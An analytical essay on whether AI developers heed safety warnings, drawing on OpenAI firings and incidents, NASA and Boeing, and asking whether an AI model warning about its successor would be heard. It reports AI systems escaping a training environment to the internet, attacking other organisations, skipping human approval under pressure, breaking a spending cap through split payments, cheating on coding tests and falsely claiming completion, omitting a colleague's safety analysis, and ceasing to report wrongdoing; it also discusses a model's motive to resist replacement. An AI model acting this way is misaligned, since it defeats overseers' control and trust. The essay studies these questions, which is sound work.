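The two sides agree on some of the facts. Korbak and Balesni acknowledge using disappearing messages, which Korbak calls ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI had not approved Signal but says using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Wang says she opened one sensitive email by mistake in September and reported it immediately. OpenAI says her access was not itself the problem.

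The remaining dispute is whether OpenAI would have fired people who broke the same rules but had not campaigned on safety. Korbak thinks it would not have, and wrote that he lost his job because he had spent months raising concerns about monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni was less sure, and said part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people, as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

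OpenAI's record makes some observers doubt its account. In April 2024 it fired another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak, though he maintains he shared only a harmless brainstorming document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sides mostly with the researchers but accepts that a company may have good reasons for a dismissal that it can't publish. The available evidence does not show that OpenAI fired the three for their views, but it doesn't rule that out either, since OpenAI has described the misconduct only in outline.

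The effect on other staff depends less on the company's motives. Employees who can't tell which act led to the dismissals may avoid anything like the acts that could have. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or speak to outsiders, though this is his report of what they said. His job was somewhat like that of Boeing's authorised representatives, in that OpenAI paid him while outside investigators relied on him for access.

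In a letter of 8 October the researchers urged OpenAI to bring in outside safety auditors as it had promised, to keep its models monitorable, and to let its staff talk openly with other safety researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but so far it has not. Later in October OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company, although METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. In their 29 October letter, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and requested answers by 13 November.

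### Earlier cases at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI overruled some of its own testers and admitted it within days. It had updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, partly by training it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but automated tests looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released the update on 25 April. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

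In a post the following week, OpenAI said it had weighed the testers' impressions against favourable numbers and made the wrong call. None of its pre-release tests measured flattery, so the numbers could not have shown the fault. Hardy and Mulloy had likewise asked for a measurement that nobody had made, and the testers, like Boisjoly, could offer only their judgement. OpenAI promised that in future it would block a release on such impressions even if the numbers looked good. The evidence is unusually strong because the company was admitting its own mistake, though it chose what to tell and did not publish the testers' comments. In a lawsuit announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general has since made the untested claim that the company ignored safety warnings about ChatGPT from inside and outside.

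The complaints of 2024 were broader. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Altman agreed that the company had much more to do. Greg Brockman, its president, wrote that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety. The company broke up Leike's team and spread its work across other research groups.

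Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* lists eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI, including two it had reportedly fired over alleged leaks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, gave up shares in OpenAI so that he could criticise it. In June, current and former staff asked AI companies to protect employees who report risks, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). The next month, the *Washington Post* reported employees' warnings that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model. A group of senators also wrote to Altman that month, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

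Most of these people objected to OpenAI's priorities, so no single accident could prove them right the way the Challenger accident vindicated the seal engineers. But Leike made one claim that anyone with the records could check. He said his team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total.

### Warnings that were heeded

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. By its own account, the company heeded a warning from its builders, but outsiders cannot check how serious the concerns were or who made the decision. OpenAI also had good reason to look cautious that week, because its agents had attacked other organisations and an experimental model had slipped out again, and it could keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

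That escape happened on 20 September, when a model in training used a faulty setting to reach the internet, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI had recently added safeguards meant to prevent this, and a review found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that it resumed training on 1 October with further safeguards, so the pause lasted at most eleven days. OpenAI also had AI agents try to break out of its test environments, and they exposed flaws the company hadn't known about. It now trains its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages and simulated sites, without access to the live internet.

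This change was disruptive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting data centres off from the internet would make a company acting alone safer by enough to justify the disruption. OpenAI accepted some of that disruption, which is the best evidence that it took the danger seriously.

But the pause followed a breach, and the two employees had asked for something less drastic months earlier. NASA had also redesigned the booster joint only after losing a shuttle. OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and has promised to spend significantly more on catching such behaviour early. Since July, OpenAI has shown that it responds to accidents. It is harder to judge whether it would now act on a worried employee's email before anything had gone wrong, and GPT-6.1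 Astra is the only case that suggests it would.

OpenAI also decided alone when to end the pause. On 23 October it said that it had restarted training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Six days later the House Democrats asked it to keep the pause until independent oversight existed, apparently unaware that training had been running for four weeks.

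The broadest warning from AI builders has won verbal support from company leaders. After the July attack, staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for a slowdown in the development of the most advanced systems. Wang, who helped to popularise the idea as "pacing", put the number of signatures at 1,386, which she guessed was 8–10% of the staff at those companies. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that some of his peers saw a real chance of AI wiping out humanity. Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then endorsed pacing. The signers have done better than those of Szilard's petition, which went into a secret file, but the endorsements do not oblige either company to slow down.

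### Are AI companies drifting?

In a September 2026 paper, Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea of normalisation of deviance to AI companies as a group, looking for four mechanisms. The first is production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof onto those who urge caution. They find it in the competition among a few AI companies and between the United States and China. The second is false assurance from earlier success, where a company treats good test scores and a trouble-free release as proof that its next, more capable model will also be safe. The third is structural secrecy, which keeps safety researchers' findings from the people who decide on releases. Fourth, independent oversight erodes because the companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft.

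The emails of 2026 fit this scheme only in part. The executives' reported answer was about the release date, which plainly shows production pressure. But structural secrecy can't explain the outcome, since the warning reached the top. Nor does the answer show that anyone had come to see weak monitoring as safe, which is central to Vaughan's theory. It looks more like a deliberate trade of safety for speed, which is closer to Boeing's handling of simulator training than to the slow acceptance of burned O-rings, although a fuller record might show that the executives also thought the risk was small.

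Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the full evidence of drift appears only after a disaster. They also admit that the departures of safety researchers and the repeated rewriting of safety policies would look the same if companies were learning under difficult conditions. An engineer can measure the burn on an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour by an AI system is a fault at all. AI companies also know far more about this kind of danger than NASA or Boeing did, and they employ large safety teams. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't help if the structure stays the same, but they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify. They also treat companies and governments as one kind of organisation, though the two have different incentives.

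To tell drift from learning, the paper proposes collecting every published version of the companies' safety policies and checking what came before each revision. If a company is learning, its rules should change after new information about safety, and its limits on dangerous capabilities should become clearer or stricter. If it is drifting, its rules should change after rivals' moves, its wording should grow more permissive, and clauses that let it relax its standards when competitors do should become entrenched. Researchers could then place departing staff's accounts on the same timeline and see whether they match the policy record.

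Anyone can apply this test now using public documents, without waiting for an accident. By this test, OpenAI's ban on live internet access during training counts as learning, because the company tightened a rule straight after a breach. However, one revision does not establish a pattern, and safety incidents and rivals' releases now come so close together that it will often be hard to tell which prompted a change.

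Written rules may also give a misleading picture of how an organization handles warnings. NASA tightened its rules for the booster joint twice before Challenger, but Mulloy kept waiving the launch constraint. Detecting a similar pattern at an AI company would require knowing its rules and how often executives let a model go ahead despite a failed check or an objection from staff.

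## Do the lessons carry over to an AI that warns about its successor?

When OpenAI's executives put the release schedule ahead of better monitoring, the two employees who had warned them could describe the emails to reporters. A predecessor, an AI system that works on a later one, could not go to reporters if its developer overruled it. But it would have some advantages that no engineer at Thiokol, NASA or Boeing had. Some causes of failure would be milder for it and others worse.

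### The missing test

Roger Boisjoly could not put a number on the danger of cold seals, and Columbia's engineers could not assess the wing without photographs. An AI that warns about its successor could often produce the missing evidence itself. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, each Claude agent repeatedly proposed a way to train out a fault, tried it and had the result scored, for up to two days. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best proposals from experienced human researchers. They cost about $4 an hour in usage fees, while the team paid the humans $150 an hour. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Still, an agent this quick and cheap could train a small trial version of the successor and look for the behaviour it had warned about.

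Ding and Zhan (2026), in *Trains but Doesn't Learn*, built an alarm for training runs that look healthy while the model learns nothing useful. The alarm caught 11 of 12 runs with severely corrupted training data but none of the 11 with subtle corruption, which showed up only in a separate test of the finished model. Misalignment may be even harder to measure than subtle corruption. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers therefore have to judge it by substitutes such as honesty tests.

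A predecessor also needs computing power to run the test, and the developer controls that. A developer in a hurry could refuse, much as Linda Ham ended the effort to get pictures of Columbia, though it would be harder to defend refusing a test that needs little computing power.

### A record of past warnings

NASA could not have known how often Boisjoly's warnings proved right, because shuttles rarely failed. A developer could test a predecessor's warnings before relying on them. The developer might train 200 small practice models, plant faults in half of them, and count how often the predecessor warned about the faulty ones and about the sound ones. Together, those two rates show how strongly a warning indicates a fault.

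The practice models would contain only faults that people know how to plant. The predecessor might also behave differently in practice, since models can pick up small clues about who wrote a text and could perhaps tell a planted fault from a real one. But even a rough record would be better than what NASA had in 1986, when its engineers' and managers' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of a thousand and neither side had a record to support its estimate.

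### Getting the warning to someone who can act

Thiokol's objection reached managers at the Marshall center but not the officials who approved the launch. An AI could send a warning about its successor to a whole board at once, but only if the developer had given it a way to do so.

Dividing the work among many AI agents can also recreate the problem. *EAIR* (2026) describes 60 simulated runs in which agents handled customer complaints under pressure to meet performance targets. Together they could spend $40 a quarter on compensation, and each could approve up to $20 alone. In 47 runs they broke the shared cap through payments that were each within one agent's limit, although they had access to the cap. They did so in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure, which included warnings from a manager. That difference is small enough to be chance, and there was no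 group without pressure. The splitting of the decision is a more useful finding than the effect of pressure, because Boeing's questions about MCAS also got separate answers that nobody put together.

An engineer can approach a regulator, claim protection as a whistleblower or resign in public, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, but a predecessor model has none of these options. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a partial remedy for human staff. It would let even junior technical workers pause a training run, with a senior person's approval needed for a pause of more than about an hour. Construction and manufacturing firms have similar stop-work rules. A developer could give a predecessor the same brief power. A false alarm would waste an hour, but if the problem were real, a senior person would have to decide whether to continue.

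### Changing the builder's mind

Fear for one's career should matter less to an AI, which has no career. But a developer can retrain a model until it stops objecting, or replace it with a version that never objected. Thiokol could move Allan McDonald to another job, but it couldn't make him believe that the seals had been safe.

The post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* says that if an AI refuses to do the work, the company can try again until it complies, or punish it for refusing. One commenter predicted that leaders would likewise press researchers to train out an AI's warnings. This could also happen unintentionally. If staff found a model's warnings tiresome and marked them as unhelpful, training on their ratings would make warnings rarer. The possibility of having its warnings trained out is the clearest way in which a predecessor's position is worse than an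 engineer's.

The AI's best defence is that it does so much of the work that losing its cooperation would slow the developer down. But that gives it little power if the developer can start a new copy that cooperates.

### Asking ten times

An engineer who has objected once remembers doing so and can complain if a manager asks again, but a fresh copy of a model has no access to earlier copies' answers unless somebody gives it the record.

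Suppose a successor is dangerous, and its predecessor warns against it 80% of the time and approves it 20%. The answers vary because a language model chooses its words partly at random. If the developer asks ten times and the answers are independent, the chance that all ten are warnings is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The developer therefore has about an 89% chance of getting at least one approval, which it could file while ignoring the warnings.

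A team acting in good faith could decide after a first warning that its question was unclear and reword it, then add a reassuring test result, then try a newer version of the predecessor. Thiokol's managers also changed their answer after half an hour, with no new data.

Suppose also, as in the invented example of 1,000 launches, that 2% of successors are dangerous and that the predecessor warns about 10% of the sound ones. If the predecessor approves on the first answer, the chance that the successor is dangerous falls from 2% to about 0.5%. If the developer asks ten times and accepts any approval, the chance falls only to 1.8%, because a developer who asks that often will nearly always get one.

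In practice, a model's answers to the same request are not fully independent. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took harmful requests that seven fairly small models refuse when randomness is switched off, then asked each one ten times at an unusually high level of randomness. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38% of the requests got at least one coherent non-refusal. The models refused 91.9% of the time on average, so if the answers were independent, about 57% of requests would have gotten at least one non-refusal. The gap exists partly because the lower figures exclude incoherent answers, but non-refusals also seem to cluster on particular requests.

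Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small models on 876 harmful requests at ordinary settings, sampling each request 20 times. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew more than one kind of decision. Decisions were least stable on requests about copyright, where the harm is debatable, and most stable on requests about self-harm. Whether a successor is safe enough is also debatable, so a predecessor's answers might vary more than its refusals to explain bomb-making, though neither experiment measured that.

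A rule fixed beforehand would take away the developer's freedom to choose among the answers. The table compares four rules for ten independent answers.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous successor goes ahead | Chance that a sound successor is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead if any of ten answers approves | 89% | Almost none |
| Count only the first answer | 20% | 10% |
| Stop if any of ten answers is a warning | Almost none | 65% |
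| Stop if at least five of ten answers are warnings | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The last rule makes asking repeatedly useful because it counts every answer. How well it works depends on how independent the answers are. If all ten answers always agreed, every rule in the table would give the same result as asking once.

The developer would also have to settle in advance the wording of the question, the evidence the predecessor sees and which version of the predecessor to ask. Otherwise it could keep asking until it got the answer it wanted, much as some of Chen and colleagues' agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The team had each agent write up its method and froze the text before any result came in, so that nobody could change it afterwards. A developer could likewise freeze its question and what it will do after each possible answer.

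*Harness as an Asset* (2026) describes software meant to keep such rules in force. If a project manager tells a team to bypass a safety warning to meet a deadline, an ordinary language model may comply. The software instead reports a failure, and the team can continue only through a formal process that leaves a timestamped record. This works only if nobody can quietly edit the rule. Barkett and colleagues would also require managers to answer objections in writing, and would have objections also go to someone outside the chain of command responsible for the deadline. Otherwise a manager could set the rule aside alone, as Lawrence Mulloy did with his launch constraint.

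No counting rule protects against a predecessor that has learned to warn less. If retraining cut the rate at which it warns about dangerous successors from 80% to 40%, the five-in-ten rule would let 63% of them through. The developer would need to repeat the practice test with planted faults after every round of training, and treat a falling score as a reason to stop relying on the predecessor's approvals.

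### Do models keep objecting under pressure?

Researchers have tested parts of this question, mostly by giving models invented jobs and then pressuring them. In the experiments described here, they never asked a model to judge its successor.

Ding and Zhan came closest, because their agents had to train and deliver AI models for customers. Each agent was supposed to get a human's approval before the finished model was deployed. The researchers added sentences to the customer's request that cited a deadline, someone's authority or money already spent. They ran 30 trials for each agent under each condition and counted how often the agent kept the approval step.

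| Model | No pressure | Deadline | Authority | Money already spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 87% | 20% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ding and Zhan conclude that only older, cheaper models have this weakness. That is probably part of the explanation, but GPT-5.4-mini was also in the cheaper group and never skipped the approval. Ding and Zhan describe a failing agent as one that "recognizes the risk and ships anyway", because even the weaker models refused every impossible request. But the agents skipped approval on other requests, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent had recognised a particular risk before ignoring it.

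Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested whether models hold to a professional judgement when a superior disagrees without giving a reason. Each model played a junior member of an audit team and estimated a figure in a client's accounts, such as a reserve for bad debts. It then read that the partner in charge thought the estimate too high or too low. The partner's disagreement alone shifted the average estimate in nine of the 12 setups. The study ran 9,050 trials in total, including some with other challengers. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 moved almost only towards the more cautious figure, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and several smaller models moved whichever way the partner pushed.

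In another version, the partner hinted that the model was the front runner for promotion. The models then changed their estimates less, and their responses described the hint as a threat to their independence. This is encouraging for a predecessor, because a manager who wants to launch would push it to be less cautious, and the strongest models resisted that kind of pressure. However, the pressure was mild, since it was a single message with nothing at stake. A model's warnings also carry less information if it warns more strongly whenever a superior hints that it should.

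Other results are less reassuring. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents goals that clashed with their rules, such as a trip that only a flight could complete in time and a ban on flying. Agents tended to sacrifice the rule, and those with stronger reasoning did so faster because they were better at writing justifications. The newest models Ding and Zhan tested never gave way, but those agents could ask a human for approval and still finish the job, whereas agents that obeyed the flying ban could not. A warning about a successor is more like the flying ban, because heeding it slows the project. Jiang and Tang suggest keeping the pressure away from the part of the system that makes the decision, which a developer could do by asking for the safety judgement without mentioning the release date.

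*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes one exchange in which a model, told to proceed with a drug launch, authorises the shipment and leaves a colleague's safety analysis out of the materials it sends. One transcript isn't enough to tell how common such behaviour is.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) contains the most worrying evidence, because the model kept refusing to do wrong but became less likely to tell anyone. The researchers trained copies of one model to work together as a company and rewarded the whole team for its results. At ten points during training, they put teams through three safety scenarios, running each one 30 times.

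In one scenario, managers asked engineers to sign a doctored safety report on a product that could catch fire. At least 99% refused at every stage of training. The share who also reported it to the regulator fell from 68% early in training to 36–38%, rose back to 68%, and ended at 53%. In another scenario, modelled on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, other agents urged the team to join a cyberattack. None did, but the share of runs in which anyone told the human evaluators fell from 77% to 20% and then to almost zero, even while agents in nearly every run were still considering it. A third scenario offered agents the chance to take control from a human committee. None took it, but reports to an independent inspector fell from 100% of runs to at most 7%.

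The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though they did not test this. If they are right, an organisation can stop receiving warnings even if no manager discourages them. The model was much weaker than the current best, and developers of stronger models may reward reporting. But a predecessor that quietly declines to take part does not warn anyone, and neither did Rodney Rocha's unsent email.

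### Is an overruled AI warning on record?

There seems to be no public record of a developer going ahead with a new AI system after its predecessor warned that it was unsafe. That is only weak evidence that this has not happened. The public learned about OpenAI's emails because employees talked, and about Boeing's because Congress could demand them. A model's objection would be in logs that only its developer holds, possibly among thousands of routine comments, and people might not recognize it as a warning. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that even an invited investigator may be unable to publish such a case.

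### Why a developer may doubt the warning

A developer can have good reason to discount a model's warning about its successor, because models often misreport their own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished.

*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* points out that a model that builds a better model is building its own replacement. A misaligned model that wanted to keep running would therefore have a motive to call its successor dangerous, whether or not it was. One reader of the post described a tabletop exercise in which the person playing an aligned AI openly held back its abilities, and the other players on its side assumed it was misaligned. The exercise isn't evidence about how real AI systems behave, but it is easy to imagine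 people at a real company making the same mistake.

Such doubts weaken a warning but don't cancel it. In the example with rates of 80% and 10%, a warning is eight times as likely when the successor is dangerous as when it is sound. That ratio falls to about 5.6 if there is a 5% chance that the predecessor is a schemer that always warns, and to about 2.3 if the chance is 30%.

If the developer dismisses the warning because the predecessor may be misaligned, it also has a reason to examine the predecessor's work before going on, since the predecessor did much of the work on the successor. NASA's managers never faced this problem, because doubting Boisjoly's judgement about the cold gave them no reason to think he had sabotaged the boosters.

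The best response to doubt is evidence that does not depend on trusting the source. A predecessor that supplies a test human staff or an outside group can run themselves is in a much stronger position than one that offers only its opinion, because its motives matter much less. William LeMessurier's warning had this kind of outside support.

Precautions against a manipulative AI can also prevent an honest AI from warning people directly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that the staff member responsible for emergency pauses not interact with the model, in case it has learned to persuade people. This is sensible, but a predecessor's warning would then reach that person only through someone else, as Thiokol's did. Sending that person the tests without the model's arguments might be a workable compromise.

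### When no warning comes

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three ways that a plan to have AI systems align their successors could fail. The predecessor may sabotage the work, the researchers may find no solution and know it, or everyone may believe an incorrect safety assessment. Only the second would reliably produce a warning.

In the third case, the predecessor shares the error. Similarly, test pilots and engineers at Boeing told worried colleagues that MCAS was not a safety problem. But a few people there did ask whether it was, whereas copies of one predecessor might all miss the error.

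Human reviewers might supply the missing doubt, but this could get harder over time. At first people would choose the research questions and judge whether the evidence was good enough. Later the agents would assemble the safety assessments, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to people. The agents might also make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers would not know to look for.

Scientists usually correct such errors by trying things and seeing them fail. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Their error harmed nobody, but a developer that deploys a misaligned successor may not get a chance to correct its mistake.

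A predecessor's warning is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than its silence is of safety. Reviewers built by other companies might share fewer blind spots, although models trained on much of the same text would still share some. The practice test with planted faults would help here too. If the predecessor missed many of the faults, nobody should read its silence as approval.

### The rival who would go ahead

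A developer might accept that the warning is probably right and continue anyway, arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise build a worse system first. This is a serious argument, and the atomic scientists started work for a similar reason. Whether it holds depends on numbers its supporters seldom state.

Suppose the successor as it stands has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a pause to repair it would cut that to 2%, and a rival's system would carry a 15% risk. Assume for simplicity that only the first such system matters. If the pause gives the rival a probability f of getting there first, the risk after pausing is

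2% × (1 − f) + 15% × f

This is less than 10% when f is below 8/13, or about 62%. To justify not pausing, the developer would therefore need to expect that a pause would probably hand the lead to its rival. A developer that ignores a credible warning is not much more careful than its rival, and if the rival's system carried the same 10% risk as the unrepaired successor, pausing would be better however likely the rival was to win.

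Assuming that only the first system matters favours going ahead. If a rival's system would be dangerous even if it came second, hurrying would add the developer's own risk to the rival's, unless being first let the developer stop the rival.

A developer that pauses might lose influence over how others build AI. It would also lose revenue, which is a real loss but much smaller than a catastrophe. The length of the pause matters a great deal, because a two-week repair is unlikely to give away a lead of several months. The rival's actual position also matters, yet many Manhattan Project scientists kept working after their fear of a German bomb had faded.

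A warning might also weaken the argument about rivals. It could not do so in 1945, because secrecy kept the scientists' evidence from other governments. An AI developer could send a predecessor's test to its competitors and ask them to run it on their own systems. If every system had the same fault, all the developers would have a reason to slow down, though a competitor could still ignore the result.

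The same reasoning could persuade the predecessor itself. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* suggested that an AI might continue because another company's AI would otherwise do the work. Training would also favour systems that believe whatever keeps them productive, including that their alignment methods are good enough. Another reader replied that more capable systems should be more certain about whether the danger is real, leaving less room for wishful thinking. Nobody has tested either prediction.

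### Will developers listen?

The case for optimism is that a predecessor can run the test, repeat it for a sceptic and point to its record on planted faults, which the engineers overruled in 1986 and 2003 could not do. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's release suggests that at least one developer will act on its researchers' security concerns when the recent record is bad enough.

A commenter on the same post doubts that a company would pause because its automated researcher asked it to. The most convincing arguments may be hard to explain to people, and the people hearing them will badly want to continue. Leaders may also respond by training the model to stop objecting, which would give it a reason either to resist training or to ignore real risks.

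Both views are plausible because they concern different warnings. If a predecessor shows that its successor deletes logs in one test out of five, staff can reproduce the result, and most developers would probably fix the fault, since it is embarrassing and the repair may be quick. If the predecessor reports that the successor passes every test but seems to behave well because it is being tested, the developer gets an unwelcome judgement that no simple measurement can confirm. OpenAI overruled a similar judgement from its own testers when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. A predecessor's hardest warnings would probably be of this kind, and they would come when the developer had the most to lose from delay.
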